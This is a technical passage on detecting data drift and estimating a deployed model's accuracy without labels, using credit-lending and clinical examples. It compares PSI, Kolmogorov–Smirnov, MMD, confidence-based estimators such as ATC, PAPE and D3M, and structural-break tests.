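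Some performance measures depend on how common the outcome is. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of a mobile phone company's customers will leave. The model met its targets for only two monthly steps. In the second, its precision, the share of flagged customers who did leave, fell sharply, while the share of departing customers it flagged hardly changed. Precision may have fallen because a smaller share of customers left. For example, if a model flags 60% of the customers who leave and 5% of those who stay, its precision is 57% when 10% of customers leave but only 39% when 5% do.

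Definitions also differ. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) doesn't count predictable seasonal change as drift, whereas Vela and colleagues count yearly swings in a model's error as degradation.

Published cases probably make decay look worse than it is, because spectacular failures such as Google Flu Trends attract attention and companies have little reason to report that a model still works. But companies may also keep quiet about failures. Companies that retrain often will see less decay than researchers measure in a model frozen for years. Both measurements can be correct, because only the companies' models are maintained.

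The lender can get a more relevant estimate from its own records. It could train a separate model on the loans up to each of several past dates and test them all on the same later year. If each model had the same number of training cases, differences in their error would reflect the age of their data. A change in the newest model's error from one test year to the next would suggest how much harder or easier prediction had become.

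## How can a change in the inputs be detected?

Old records can show the lender how fast its earlier models aged, but not whether something changed last month. The outcomes of recent loans would help, but a bank has to wait a year to compare them with its forecasts, because default usually means three missed payments within that time, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The inputs are available as soon as someone applies, so banks check those in the meantime.

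A monitor of this kind has four parts:

- reference data, usually from training or validation
- a window of new cases, such as last week's applicants
- a distance, which is a number that grows as the new cases depart from the reference data
- a threshold, above which the monitor raises an alarm

### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

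PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the reference data in bin i, and q_i is the share of the new cases. If the lender's applicants with stable jobs fall from 80% to 60% of the total, the PSI is

(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.0575 + 0.1386 = 0.196

The usual PSI thresholds come from a 1994 book by Lewis, according to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. Some guides, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, call a change significant above 0.2. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use such benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms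 or miss real changes.

For a continuous feature such as income, analysts often choose ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. The PSI then does not measure changes within a bin, so it would stay at zero if everyone in the top income bin doubled their income. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin has cases in one dataset and none in the other, so software has to merge bins or replace the empty bin's zero with a small number.

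### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every possible value of a feature, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new ones, and uses the largest gap as the distance. If 30% of past applicants earned 25,000 or less, compared with 42% of new ones, and no other income gives a wider gap, the distance is 0.12.

With a very large reference set and n new cases, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. A gap of 0.12 would therefore raise an alarm with 200 applicants, where the limit is 0.096, but not with 100, where it is 0.136. The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits incomes but not categories such as how someone applied (online, by phone or at a branch).

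### Changes in combinations of features

Checking one feature at a time can miss a change in how features occur together. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are under 30 and half have large debts. In the reference data, age and debt are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of applicants. Among new applicants, everyone under 30 has large debts and nobody else does. Half of the applicants are still under 30 and half still have large debts, so separate tests of age and debt detect no change.

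Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases. It requires a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two cases are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two distributions are the same, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so MMD² is zero. For the example, let k be 1 if two applicants have the same combination of age group and debt, and 0 otherwise. Two old applicants match with probability 0.25, two new ones with probability 0.5, and an old and a new one with probability 0.25. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

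With continuous features, a common kernel is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between two cases and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Analysts often base σ on the median distance between cases. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they repeatedly pool the old and new cases, split them at random into two groups and recalculate MMD². If fewer than 5% of these values are at least as large as the original, the test signals drift.

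Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new cases, and label each one "old" or "new".
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

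With 200 cases set aside, guessing would be more than 56% accurate only about 5% of the time. In the example of age and debt, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. It labels applicants "new" if they are young with large debts or older without large debts, so it correctly classifies all the new applicants and half of the earlier ones.

The classifier also helps explain a change, because the analyst can look at the features it relies on and the cases it most confidently classifies as new. But it needs enough data for both training and testing. The lender must also remove anything that reveals the date, such as an application number, or the classifier will separate the two groups perfectly even when nothing has drifted.

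### Monitoring the model's outputs

A photograph has thousands of pixels, and few of them mean much individually. An analyst can monitor the deployed model's predictions instead of the pixels, because the model reduces each photograph to a few numbers that matter for its task.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared this approach with others in *Failing Loudly*. They took two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals, and altered them in ways such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing most examples of one digit. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift. The first two apply a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each pixel or each output, with a correction for the number of tests.

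| New images | Pixels | Model's outputs | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

Monitoring the model's outputs worked best overall, and anyone with a deployed model can do it easily. The exact detection rates depend on the artificial shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, and the image classifiers they used are now old.

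Monitoring outputs can also miss changes in the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two features that shift together, one towards higher risk and one towards lower. The average forecast hardly moves, so an analyst who looks only at that average will wrongly conclude that the applicants haven't changed. Comparing the full distribution of forecasts is safer, but even the full distribution can stay the same while the inputs change.

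### Estimating label shift from predictions

Under label shift, the outputs can both signal a change and show how common each outcome has become, even though nobody has observed the new outcomes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) develop the method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and mention that epidemiologists used a version of it in 1966.

Suppose a clinic's model flags 80% of patients who have influenza and 10% of those who don't. The clinic knows these rates from the model's confusion matrix, a table that compares predictions with true outcomes on labelled data. In summer, 2% of patients have influenza, and the model flags 11.4% of all patients. In winter it flags 24%. If π is the share of winter patients who have influenza, then

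0.24 = 0.8 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π)

so π = (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 20%. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible prediction, and the analyst solves them together. The clinic can then adjust its forecasts to the new frequency or give past influenza cases more weight when it retrains the model.

The method works even if the model is inaccurate, but a weak model makes the estimate less precise. With 500 winter patients, the flagged share varies by chance by about 1.9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 − 0.1 gives an error of about 2.7 points in π. If the model flagged 30% of influenza patients and 20% of the others, the divisor would be 0.1 and the error would be about 18 points. If it flagged both groups equally often, the equation would have no unique solution. The labelled data must also include every outcome that occurs in the new data.

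The estimate depends on the label shift assumption. Suppose a wave of ordinary colds makes the model flag 23% of patients without influenza, while only 2% of patients have influenza, as in summer. The model will again flag 24% of all patients, and the clinic will wrongly conclude that a fifth of them have influenza.

### False alarms in small samples

PSI is almost always above zero, even when nothing has changed, because a sample rarely matches its reference data exactly. Potgieter and colleagues note that with B bins, n new cases and a fixed reference distribution, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom when there is no shift. That distribution has a mean of B − 1, so with ten bins PSI averages about 9/n, or 0.18 for 50 cases. By the same approximation, about 35% of drift-free samples of that size would exceed the common threshold of 0.2.

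Potgieter and colleagues also simulated how often PSI reaches 0.25, Lewis's threshold for rebuilding a model. The table gives their results for ten bins.

| New cases | No shift | Moderate shift (true PSI of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.03% |

The same moderate shift triggers a rebuild more than half the time with 50 cases and almost never with 500. A bank that applies one threshold to all its portfolios will therefore rebuild some models because their portfolios have few customers.

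A threshold that depends on the sample size n solves this problem. Scribbr's *Chi square table* (2022) shows that a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time, so a PSI above 16.9/n is unusual when nothing has changed. This threshold is 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.034 for 500.

The calculation also has to allow for chance variation in the reference data if the reference sample is small. With m reference cases, the average PSI without drift is 9 × (1/n + 1/m), so comparing this week's 500 applicants with last week's 500 gives an average twice as high as 9/n. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) shows that, with five bins and two samples of equal size, a test that ignores this variation gives false alarms about 32% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

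### Many features and many checks

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor tests 14 independent features at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

With daily checks, that means an alarm on about 15 days in a 30-day month without drift. Alarms on correlated features tend to occur together, so the number of days is usually lower.

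The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 5%/14, or about 0.36% per feature. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% per check, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict when several features have changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.36%, the next with 0.71%, and so on up to 5%. It then flags every feature up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged features are false alarms.

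Neither correction covers repeated checks. Thirty independent daily checks at 5% each still have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm in the month. (Anytime-valid tests can control this risk.)

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset with 14 features. Each day's cases were a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm.

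| Cases per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The PSI results at 50 cases fit the theory, which predicts that 14 features will produce an alarm nearly every day. At 100 cases, the theory predicts alarms on only about seven days if the features are independent, far fewer than the 29 observed. Rare categories may explain the difference, because small samples often contain no cases from them and the chi-square approximation then fails.

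The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are less trustworthy. Fourteen uncorrected tests should cause alarms on about 15 days, not 0.2 or 0.4. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it, possibly because the software corrected the tests in both versions. The paper also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about PSI in small samples but not about the effect of the correction.

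Singh also gradually raised one feature, age, by up to 20 years to test whether the methods could detect a real change. With 200 cases a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the change began, PSI on 84% and the classifier on 46%. MMD can detect almost any change in theory, but with its default settings it never raised an alarm. It compares all the features together, so a change in one can be masked by the other 13, especially if some of those have much larger numerical values and dominate the distances between cases.

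### Trivial changes in large samples

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because with enough data even a tiny difference gives a small p-value. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 new customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank can be confident that the change is real, but few bankers would care about a change that small.

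The PSI of this change is only 0.0001, so a fixed threshold would rightly not flag it. A threshold of 16.9/n would have the same problem as the p-value, since a ten-bin PSI of 0.00002 would count as significant with a million cases. The problem can be avoided by deciding how large a change matters before testing for it. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that raises an alarm only if the data show that the shift exceeds a stated tolerance, such as five percentage points in any category.

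The lender can choose the tolerance by how much a shift in the inputs would change its forecasts. If the share of applicants with stable jobs falls from 80% to 79.5%, the forecast default rate for the whole pool rises from 8% to 8.075%. If the share falls to 75%, the rate rises to 8.75%, which might justify reviewing how much money the lender sets aside for losses.

### Setting up a monitor

The window should be long enough to detect the smallest change that matters. Suppose the lender wants to notice a fall in stable jobs from 80% to 75%. With 100 applicants, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. With 500 applicants, the test would detect the fall nearly 80% of the time. Ba treats the absence of an alarm as uninformative if the test's chance of detecting the smallest relevant change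 is below 80%. But a longer window also delays the alarm and dilutes a sudden change with cases from before it. The lender could use a weekly window for large changes and a quarterly one for small ones.

The reference data need to match the season. Comparing the lender's December applications with the whole year would raise an alarm every December because of holiday hiring, while comparing them with previous Decembers would not. Comparing each month only with the month before can miss gradual change. If the share of applicants with stable jobs fell from 80% to 60% over three years, each month would differ from the last by about half a percentage point, which might never trigger an alarm.

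Monitoring a few features closely is better than testing everything the lender records. The most useful features to monitor are those with a large effect on the forecasts and those that someone outside the lender could easily change, such as the missed phone bills in the section on causes. A change in a feature that the model doesn't use can still indicate an unrecorded influence, but the threshold for such features should be higher.

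The lender can set the threshold by simulation or by replaying past data. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe drawing many samples of the current size from the reference distribution, calculating the distance for each, and using the value that only 5% of them exceed. This accounts for chance but not for ordinary fluctuations, such as an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants for a week. To account for both, the lender can run the monitor on data from a year in which the model worked well and count the alarms at different thresholds. If the distance exceeded 0.05 in two of the 52 weeks, a threshold of 0.05 should give roughly two false alarms a year. The lender can then add artificial changes to the same records to see which changes the monitor would detect.

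### What an input alarm shows

Even a real change in the inputs is not evidence that the learned relation has failed. In the first section, three different changes raised the lender's default rate from 8% to 11%. A monitor of the lender's only input, the applicant's job, would have reported the following:

| Change | Applicants with stable jobs | PSI | Old forecasts for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
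| Covariate shift | 80% → 60% | 0.196 | Still correct |
| Concept drift | 80% → 80% | 0 | Too low |
| Label shift | 80% → 79% | 0.0006 | Too low |

The monitor responds strongly to the one change that leaves the forecasts correct, but it shows little or no response to the two that make them wrong. No choice of distance measure or threshold can fix this, because concept drift can happen without changing the inputs.

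Harmless changes also occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the original training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference did not reduce the model's accuracy, and neither did a much larger shift in another dataset, where the new photographs showed the same objects from different angles. Panda and colleagues warn that methods that use only the inputs often raise false alarms of this kind in practice.

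In other cases the inputs change because of how someone measures them. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every applicant now has an extra enquiry, though nobody has become more likely to default. An input monitor would raise an alarm, but it would also raise one if more people were really looking for credit. The model's forecasts are too high after the marketing campaign, but they may still be right after a real influx of people looking for credit.

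To distinguish such cases, the lender needs either background knowledge or outcomes, unless further assumptions allow it to estimate accuracy without them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting labels for the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The method works well for photographs, which a person can label in seconds, but the lender would still have to wait up to a year to learn whether its most unusual applicants repay.

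## Can a loss of accuracy be detected without the true outcomes?

An input monitor can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so the lender would rather monitor its model's accuracy before it learns who defaults. Several methods estimate accuracy from new inputs alone. Each depends on an assumption about how P(Y|X) may have changed, and no amount of unlabelled data can replace that assumption.

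### Why no method works in every case

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. If every outcome were reversed but the distribution of inputs stayed the same, the model would be right 10% of the time.

In either world, the probability of observing a particular set of independent inputs x₁ to xₙ is

P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

A label-free method can use only the new inputs, the model and the old data. The model and the old data are the same in both worlds, and the inputs have the same distribution, P(X), so the method's results must also have the same distribution. If it raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world, it raises an alarm only 5% of the time in the second, where the model's accuracy is 10%. An accuracy estimate of 90% would be correct in the first world but 80 points too high in the second, and an estimate of 50% would be 40 points off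 in both.

The same argument applies to any change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged, such as a rise in both of the lender's default rates. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. For an arbitrary classifier, we can determine the new accuracy from the old distribution and the new P(X) only if some assumption about the shift lets us determine the new P(Y|X) from them too. Estimating a model's accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model.

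Two reasonable assumptions about how the data changed can give different estimates of accuracy. The clinic's model in the previous section flagged 80% of patients with influenza and 10% of the others. Suppose it flags everyone with one particular symptom and uses no other input. In summer, 2% of patients had influenza, so the model was right 89.8% of the time. In winter it flags 24% of patients, up from 11.4%. Under label shift, 20% of the winter patients have influenza and the model's accuracy is 88%. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient still has a 14% chance of having influenza, as in summer, and the accuracy is 79%. Data from more unlabelled patients would not help the clinic choose between these assumptions. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that types of shift are generally difficult or impossible to identify from such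 data.

### Averaging the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities, called average confidence. It requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a calibrated model, average confidence is an unbiased estimate that approaches the true accuracy as the number of cases grows.

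In the next example, P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same:

| Model's confidence | Share of cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Half | 95% | 80% |
| 75% | Half | 75% | 60% |
| Average: 85% | All | 85% | 70% |

The model receives the same kinds of input as before, so its confidence doesn't change, and the estimate stays at 85% while the true accuracy falls to 70%. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive confidence intervals. With 200 cases, the 95% interval here would run from about 80% to 90%. It excludes the true accuracy because it accounts for chance but not for the loss of calibration.

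The lender can estimate its squared error in a similar way. If a forecast p is correct, its expected squared error is p × (1 − p), and the lender can average this over the new applicants. The table compares the estimate with the true error after several changes.

| Change | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Stable jobs fall from 80% to 60% of applicants | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
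| Both default rates rise, to 7.5% and 25% | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| Half of the applicants without stable jobs claim to have one | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| A software fault records a quarter of stable jobs as unstable | 0.0925 | 0.0745 |

The estimated accuracy is exactly right under covariate shift. It doesn't change when default rates rise, and when applicants lie about their jobs, it goes up while the model's actual accuracy falls.

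The lender sees the same fall in recorded stable jobs whether such jobs have become rarer or its software is faulty. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this ambiguity by reproducing a change on old, labelled data. If the lender knows about the fault, it can alter a quarter of the stable jobs in its old records in the same way and measure the model's error on the altered records. The error is 0.0745, so repairing the software would lower it by 0.0045. In experiments with simulated faults, separating faults from changes in the population generally improved the estimates. But the method requires knowing whether the software or the population has changed.

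### Setting a threshold on confidence

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is a method by Garg and colleagues that doesn't need the confidence levels to match the true percentages. It works in three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on old, labelled data that it was not trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of old cases below it.
3. Use the share of new cases below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

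Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and exactly 100 of its answers have a confidence below 62%. If 180 of its next 1,000 answers fall below 62%, ATC estimates an accuracy of 82%. This assumes that the number of answers below the threshold still matches the number of errors, even if they aren't the same answers.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that trains two models and uses their rate of disagreement as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

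| New data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, images from other collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in each of these tests, but its error nearly tripled when the classes contained unfamiliar subgroups, as when a model trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. Its success with the ImageNet classes was therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on unfamiliar subgroups.

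### Recalibrating for a new mix of cases

Covariate shift alone can spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a model answers both easy and hard cases with 80% confidence, and is right in 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the model is calibrated. If 80% of the new cases are hard, only 74% of these answers are right.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a method called PAPE. It uses a classifier that distinguishes old data from new to estimate how much more or less common each kind of case has become. In the example, hard cases get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and easy ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. PAPE then recalibrates the model on the weighted old data, which gives the correct figure of 74%. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy can't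 exceed the average calibration error. In the earlier example of a fall from 85% to 70%, both errors were 15 points.

PAPE assumes that P(Y|X) has stayed the same and that the old data include every kind of new case. If the old data contain no self-employed applicants, for instance, PAPE has no cases it can reweight to represent new ones.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on American census data, with 959 combinations of model and dataset. They trained each model on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on data from 2016 and estimated performance for batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in units of the variation that chance causes between batches of that size. CBPE, a simpler version of PAPE, recalibrates on the old data without weighting them.

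| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.8 even if nothing had changed, so PAPE was close to the best possible result. ATC, which had done very well on images, was hardly better than assuming no change. Kivimäki and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of such methods depends heavily on the case.

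The census test probably favoured PAPE, because the old and new data were at most two years apart and each comparison stayed within one state. When a similar model was moved between two states, as described in the section on decay, most of the accuracy it lost came from changes in P(Y|X), so PAPE could not have estimated that loss correctly.

### Checking whether models disagree

The straight line and the curve in the first section gave similar forecasts of default for past applicants but very different ones for applicants with larger debts. A lender that had fitted both would know, without waiting for outcomes, that its old data wasn't enough to determine the risk of these new applicants.

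Disagreement methods use this kind of warning, assuming that models trained on the same data tend to disagree where they are wrong. That assumption fails if the models share a mistake. For example, two models that both rely on missed phone bills will keep agreeing after phone companies automate payments. Shared mistakes may also explain the error of 17.9 points for Amazon reviews, since both models were versions of the same pretrained language model.

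Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, train a second model to imitate the deployed one and raise an alarm when the imitation gets worse. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, use a single model and monitor how many cases fall in its region of uncertainty, near the boundary between two answers. Both methods can ignore some changes in the inputs that don't affect the model's decisions. Sethi and Kantardzic describe theirs as tracking P(Y|X) "vicariously", which is possible only when P(Y|X) and the inputs change together.

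### How D3M works

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a three-stage disagreement method designed to raise an alarm only when accuracy falls.

1. **Training.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single set of scores. The network's official answers come from the average of this distribution. Random draws from it give alternative answers.
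2. **Calibration.** D3M takes a random sample of old cases that were not used for training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. It calculates how often each set differs from the official answers and records the highest rate. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a reference distribution of maximum disagreement.
3. **Deployment.** D3M calculates the maximum disagreement for an equally large batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above, say, the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

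If 90% of the reference values are below 24%, for example, a new batch with a maximum disagreement of 30% sets off an alarm. When nothing has changed, about 10% of batches set off a false alarm. The owner doesn't need the original training data after calibration, which matters for hospitals that can't keep patients' records on every device.

D3M is designed to ignore harmless shifts by measuring only disagreement. If a hospital starts to receive more patients whose cases are easy for the network, a test of the inputs may raise an alarm, but the alternative answers will mostly match the official ones.

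### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches every model in a family whose error on the old data is no higher than the deployed model's. The main argument assumes that the true rule for assigning outcomes belongs to this family and hasn't changed. The deployed model's error rate is then its rate of disagreement with the true rule, so if the error rate rises, at least one model in the family (the true rule) disagrees with the deployed model more than before.

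D3M can still miss the loss, because it monitors only the maximum disagreement. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of old cases and another model in the family is wrong on a different 5%, so they disagree on 10%. On the new cases, the deployed model is wrong 9% of the time, and no model in the family disagrees with it on more than 9% of cases. The maximum disagreement has fallen from 10% to 9%, while the error rate has nearly doubled. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such situations the detection rate is no better than roughly the false alarm rate, however many cases there are. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

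They also state a condition under which more disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement between the two models would have to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε limits the error on old data and κ limits how much the probability of any event has changed. Disagreement between two fixed models is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The proof therefore doesn't establish that an alarm means lost accuracy. Two models that fit the old data may disagree about the new cases even when the deployed model is right about them.

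The assumption that the true rule hasn't changed excludes concept drift. If both of the lender's default rates rise and its applicants stay the same, the alternative answers disagree no more than before. With a false alarm rate of 10%, D3M would raise an alarm in 10% of batches, the same rate as if nothing had changed.

### Experiments with D3M

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often three methods detected the shift from 50 new cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that must train new models during deployment, using the original training data.

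| New data | D3M | Detectron | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 images | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M was less accurate than Detectron on two of the three shifts, but more convenient. With 200 cases, it detected each of the three shifts at least 99% of the time. Small batches gave erratic results. For the heart patients, the detection rate fell from 38% with 10 cases to 25% with 20, and with 50 cases its standard deviation between training runs was 33 percentage points.

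These figures probably overstate how well D3M would work in practice. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how often it detected the deterioration, which a user couldn't do before a harmful shift had happened. They also counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unused old data, though a user could apply the same check before deployment.

They then used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did much worse on patients over 85, and every method, including D3M, detected this. The result for later years is better evidence for D3M, because any monitor that included age would detect such a large change in the patients. But that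 result covers only one harmless shift.

### Other recent detectors

Newer methods have the same limitation. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that only drift in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, is detectable without outcomes. Their method, developed at American Express, splits large datasets into batches to compare them faster, but it tests for a change in the inputs, not a loss of accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcomes does not.

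Other work makes different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcomes and a few features to shift together. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that uses the frequency of each outcome in the training data as its reference. As the detectors' predictions shifted, the method's estimates were more stable than the detectors' average confidence, and most were within 10 points of the true value. The estimates would presumably be less accurate if the outcomes themselves became more or less common than in the training data.

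Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions and tested a monitor that combined several label-free indicators. The monitor detected every case of covariate shift and every case where the inputs and P(Y|X) changed together, but no case where only P(Y|X) changed.

### When are these estimates useful?

Label-free estimates are most useful when the lender knows why its inputs have changed and has good reason to think the relation between inputs and outcomes still holds. If a factory closure leaves fewer applicants with stable jobs, the lender can immediately estimate how far the overall default rate will rise and put money aside for the losses. When the outcomes arrive, the lender can compare them with its estimates. If the estimates were accurate, the relation held for those loans, but it may have changed for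 this month's.

A steady estimate is no reassurance when someone has a reason to change the relation between inputs and outcomes without visibly changing the inputs. Solozobov gives the example of fraudsters who make their transactions resemble legitimate ones. A model may then classify the fraud as legitimate with high confidence because of that resemblance. A new bankruptcy law could also raise default rates among loan applicants who look the same as before.

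Disagreement and low confidence can also help decide which cases to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines label-free estimates with requests for labels on selected cases. But labelling only the uncertain cases would miss the model's confident errors, so some labels should come from cases chosen at random. In the example where accuracy fell from 85% to 70% while confidence stayed the same, labelling 50 random cases would usually reveal the drop, even though a million unlabelled cases would not.

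## How can drift be detected once outcomes are known?

Once outcomes arrive, a monitor can detect concept drift by comparing them with the forecasts, even when the inputs look the same. But a run of bad forecasts may also be due to chance. Statisticians have devised several rules for distinguishing drift from chance, which differ in how many labelled cases they need and how often they raise false alarms.

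### Testing a fitted relation for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a change in a fitted relation at a known date. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then fits separate lines to the periods before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

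S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in each line. Suppose an economist has 120 quarters of data on output and inflation. If the squared errors sum to 150 around a single line and 116 around two separate lines, F is (34/2)/(116/116) = 17. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5% of the time.

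When the date of the break is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every date except those near the ends of the record and take the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the 5% threshold rises from 3.1 to about 5.9 if the search covers the middle 70% of the record. An economist who picks the most suspicious date from a graph and then uses the 3.1 threshold will find too many breaks.

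The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", doesn't need a date for the change either. The analyst fits the relation to the earliest observations, forecasts the next one, then refits with that observation included and repeats. The test adds up the forecast errors, measured in standard deviations. If the relation is stable, the errors mostly cancel. With 100 forecasts, the 5% limits on the sum widen from about ±9.5 at the start to ±28 at the end.

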